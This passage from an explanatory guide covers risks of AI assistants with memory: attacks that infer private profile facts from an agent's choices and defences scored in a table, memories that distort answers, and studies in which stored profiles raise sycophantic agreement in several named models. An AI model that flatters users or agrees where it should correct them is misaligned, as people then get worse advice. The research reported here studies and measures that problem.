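One remedy is to store summaries instead of the original text. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which this reduced word-for-word extraction of planted secrets by 64% to 76%, with almost no loss of useful memory. But summaries don't prevent an outsider from inferring facts from choices, so they also tested three defences that act on the agent's replies. The last four columns give its scores on four kinds of personalised task:

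| Defence | Profile recovered (lower is better) | Multiple choice | Everyday tasks | Tool use | Questions about past chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks whether each reply is appropriate to share | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Considers how the other party could use each reply | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Withholds choices that the profile has changed | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

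Against the first two defences, the attack still recovered about 65% and 90% of what it recovered without any defence. The third defence reduced recovery further by withholding some of the personalised choices that made the agent useful. None of the third defence's settings both stopped the attack and kept the agent's full performance.

This trade-off is hard to avoid, because a choice that depends on a private fact is evidence of that fact. An agent that books step-free rooms for everyone reveals nothing about who needs them, which is another advantage of good defaults. A developer should use sensitive facts only where they improve the result enough to justify the exposure.

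### Memories that distort the answer

A stored fact can be true and still make an answer worse. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user who asks for audio to help them sleep. The assistant searches its memory and finds that they like music with a strong rhythm, because both concern audio, and it may recommend that music even though it is unsuitable for sleep. The paper reports that this kind of mistake is widespread among language models. It proposes having the assistant work out from the request whether a memory is relevant before using it. The researchers tested this method on their own benchmark and on a large commercial assistant, and report that it has significant potential to reduce the problem.

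Memory can also affect how a model reasons about feelings. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) examines this effect. A developer can test for it by describing a situation whose correct interpretation does not depend on who is asking, then changing only the stored profile. If the model interprets a colleague's curt email as angry when the user is a cleaner but as hurried when the user is a director, the profile is distorting the answer. Running the same scenario without a profile shows which of the two answers the profile changed.

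### Profiles that make assistants too agreeable

Knowing what somebody believes makes it easier to tell them what they want to hear. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 students use a chatbot for their own purposes for two weeks. The students asked an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then gave each student's history, or a memory profile based on it, to five models and asked them for advice on personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Another model judged whether the advice included any criticism of the person asking.

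With a memory profile, overly agreeable advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. However, Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the full conversations and 15% more agreeable with artificial conversations unrelated to the user. Some of the effect may therefore come from having any long conversation in the prompt.

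Users are often right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted agreement as a fault only when the assistant should have corrected or questioned the user. They wrote 3,298 messages, each tied to a particular invented user and designed to draw the model's agreement, and gave them to 14 models. Putting that user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points.

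They also included controls that a comparison with and without a user model needs. A conversation with a different invented person also raised inappropriate agreement, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Prompt length therefore does not explain the increase, and knowledge of this particular user does not explain it alone. Social context in general seems to make the models more agreeable.

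Developers can influence inappropriate agreement in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an automated judge whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising these values increased inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so other instructions might matter less.

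*OP-Bench* (2026) suggests further tests for assistants with a memory. It checks whether the assistant accepts false statements related to the user's profile, endorses exaggerated versions of the user's values, or confirms memories that it does not have. For example, a traveller might say, "As I told you last week, I'm fine with stairs", when every record shows that they need step-free rooms. The assistant should say that it has no record of being told this and ask whether the traveller needs a step-free room before it books.
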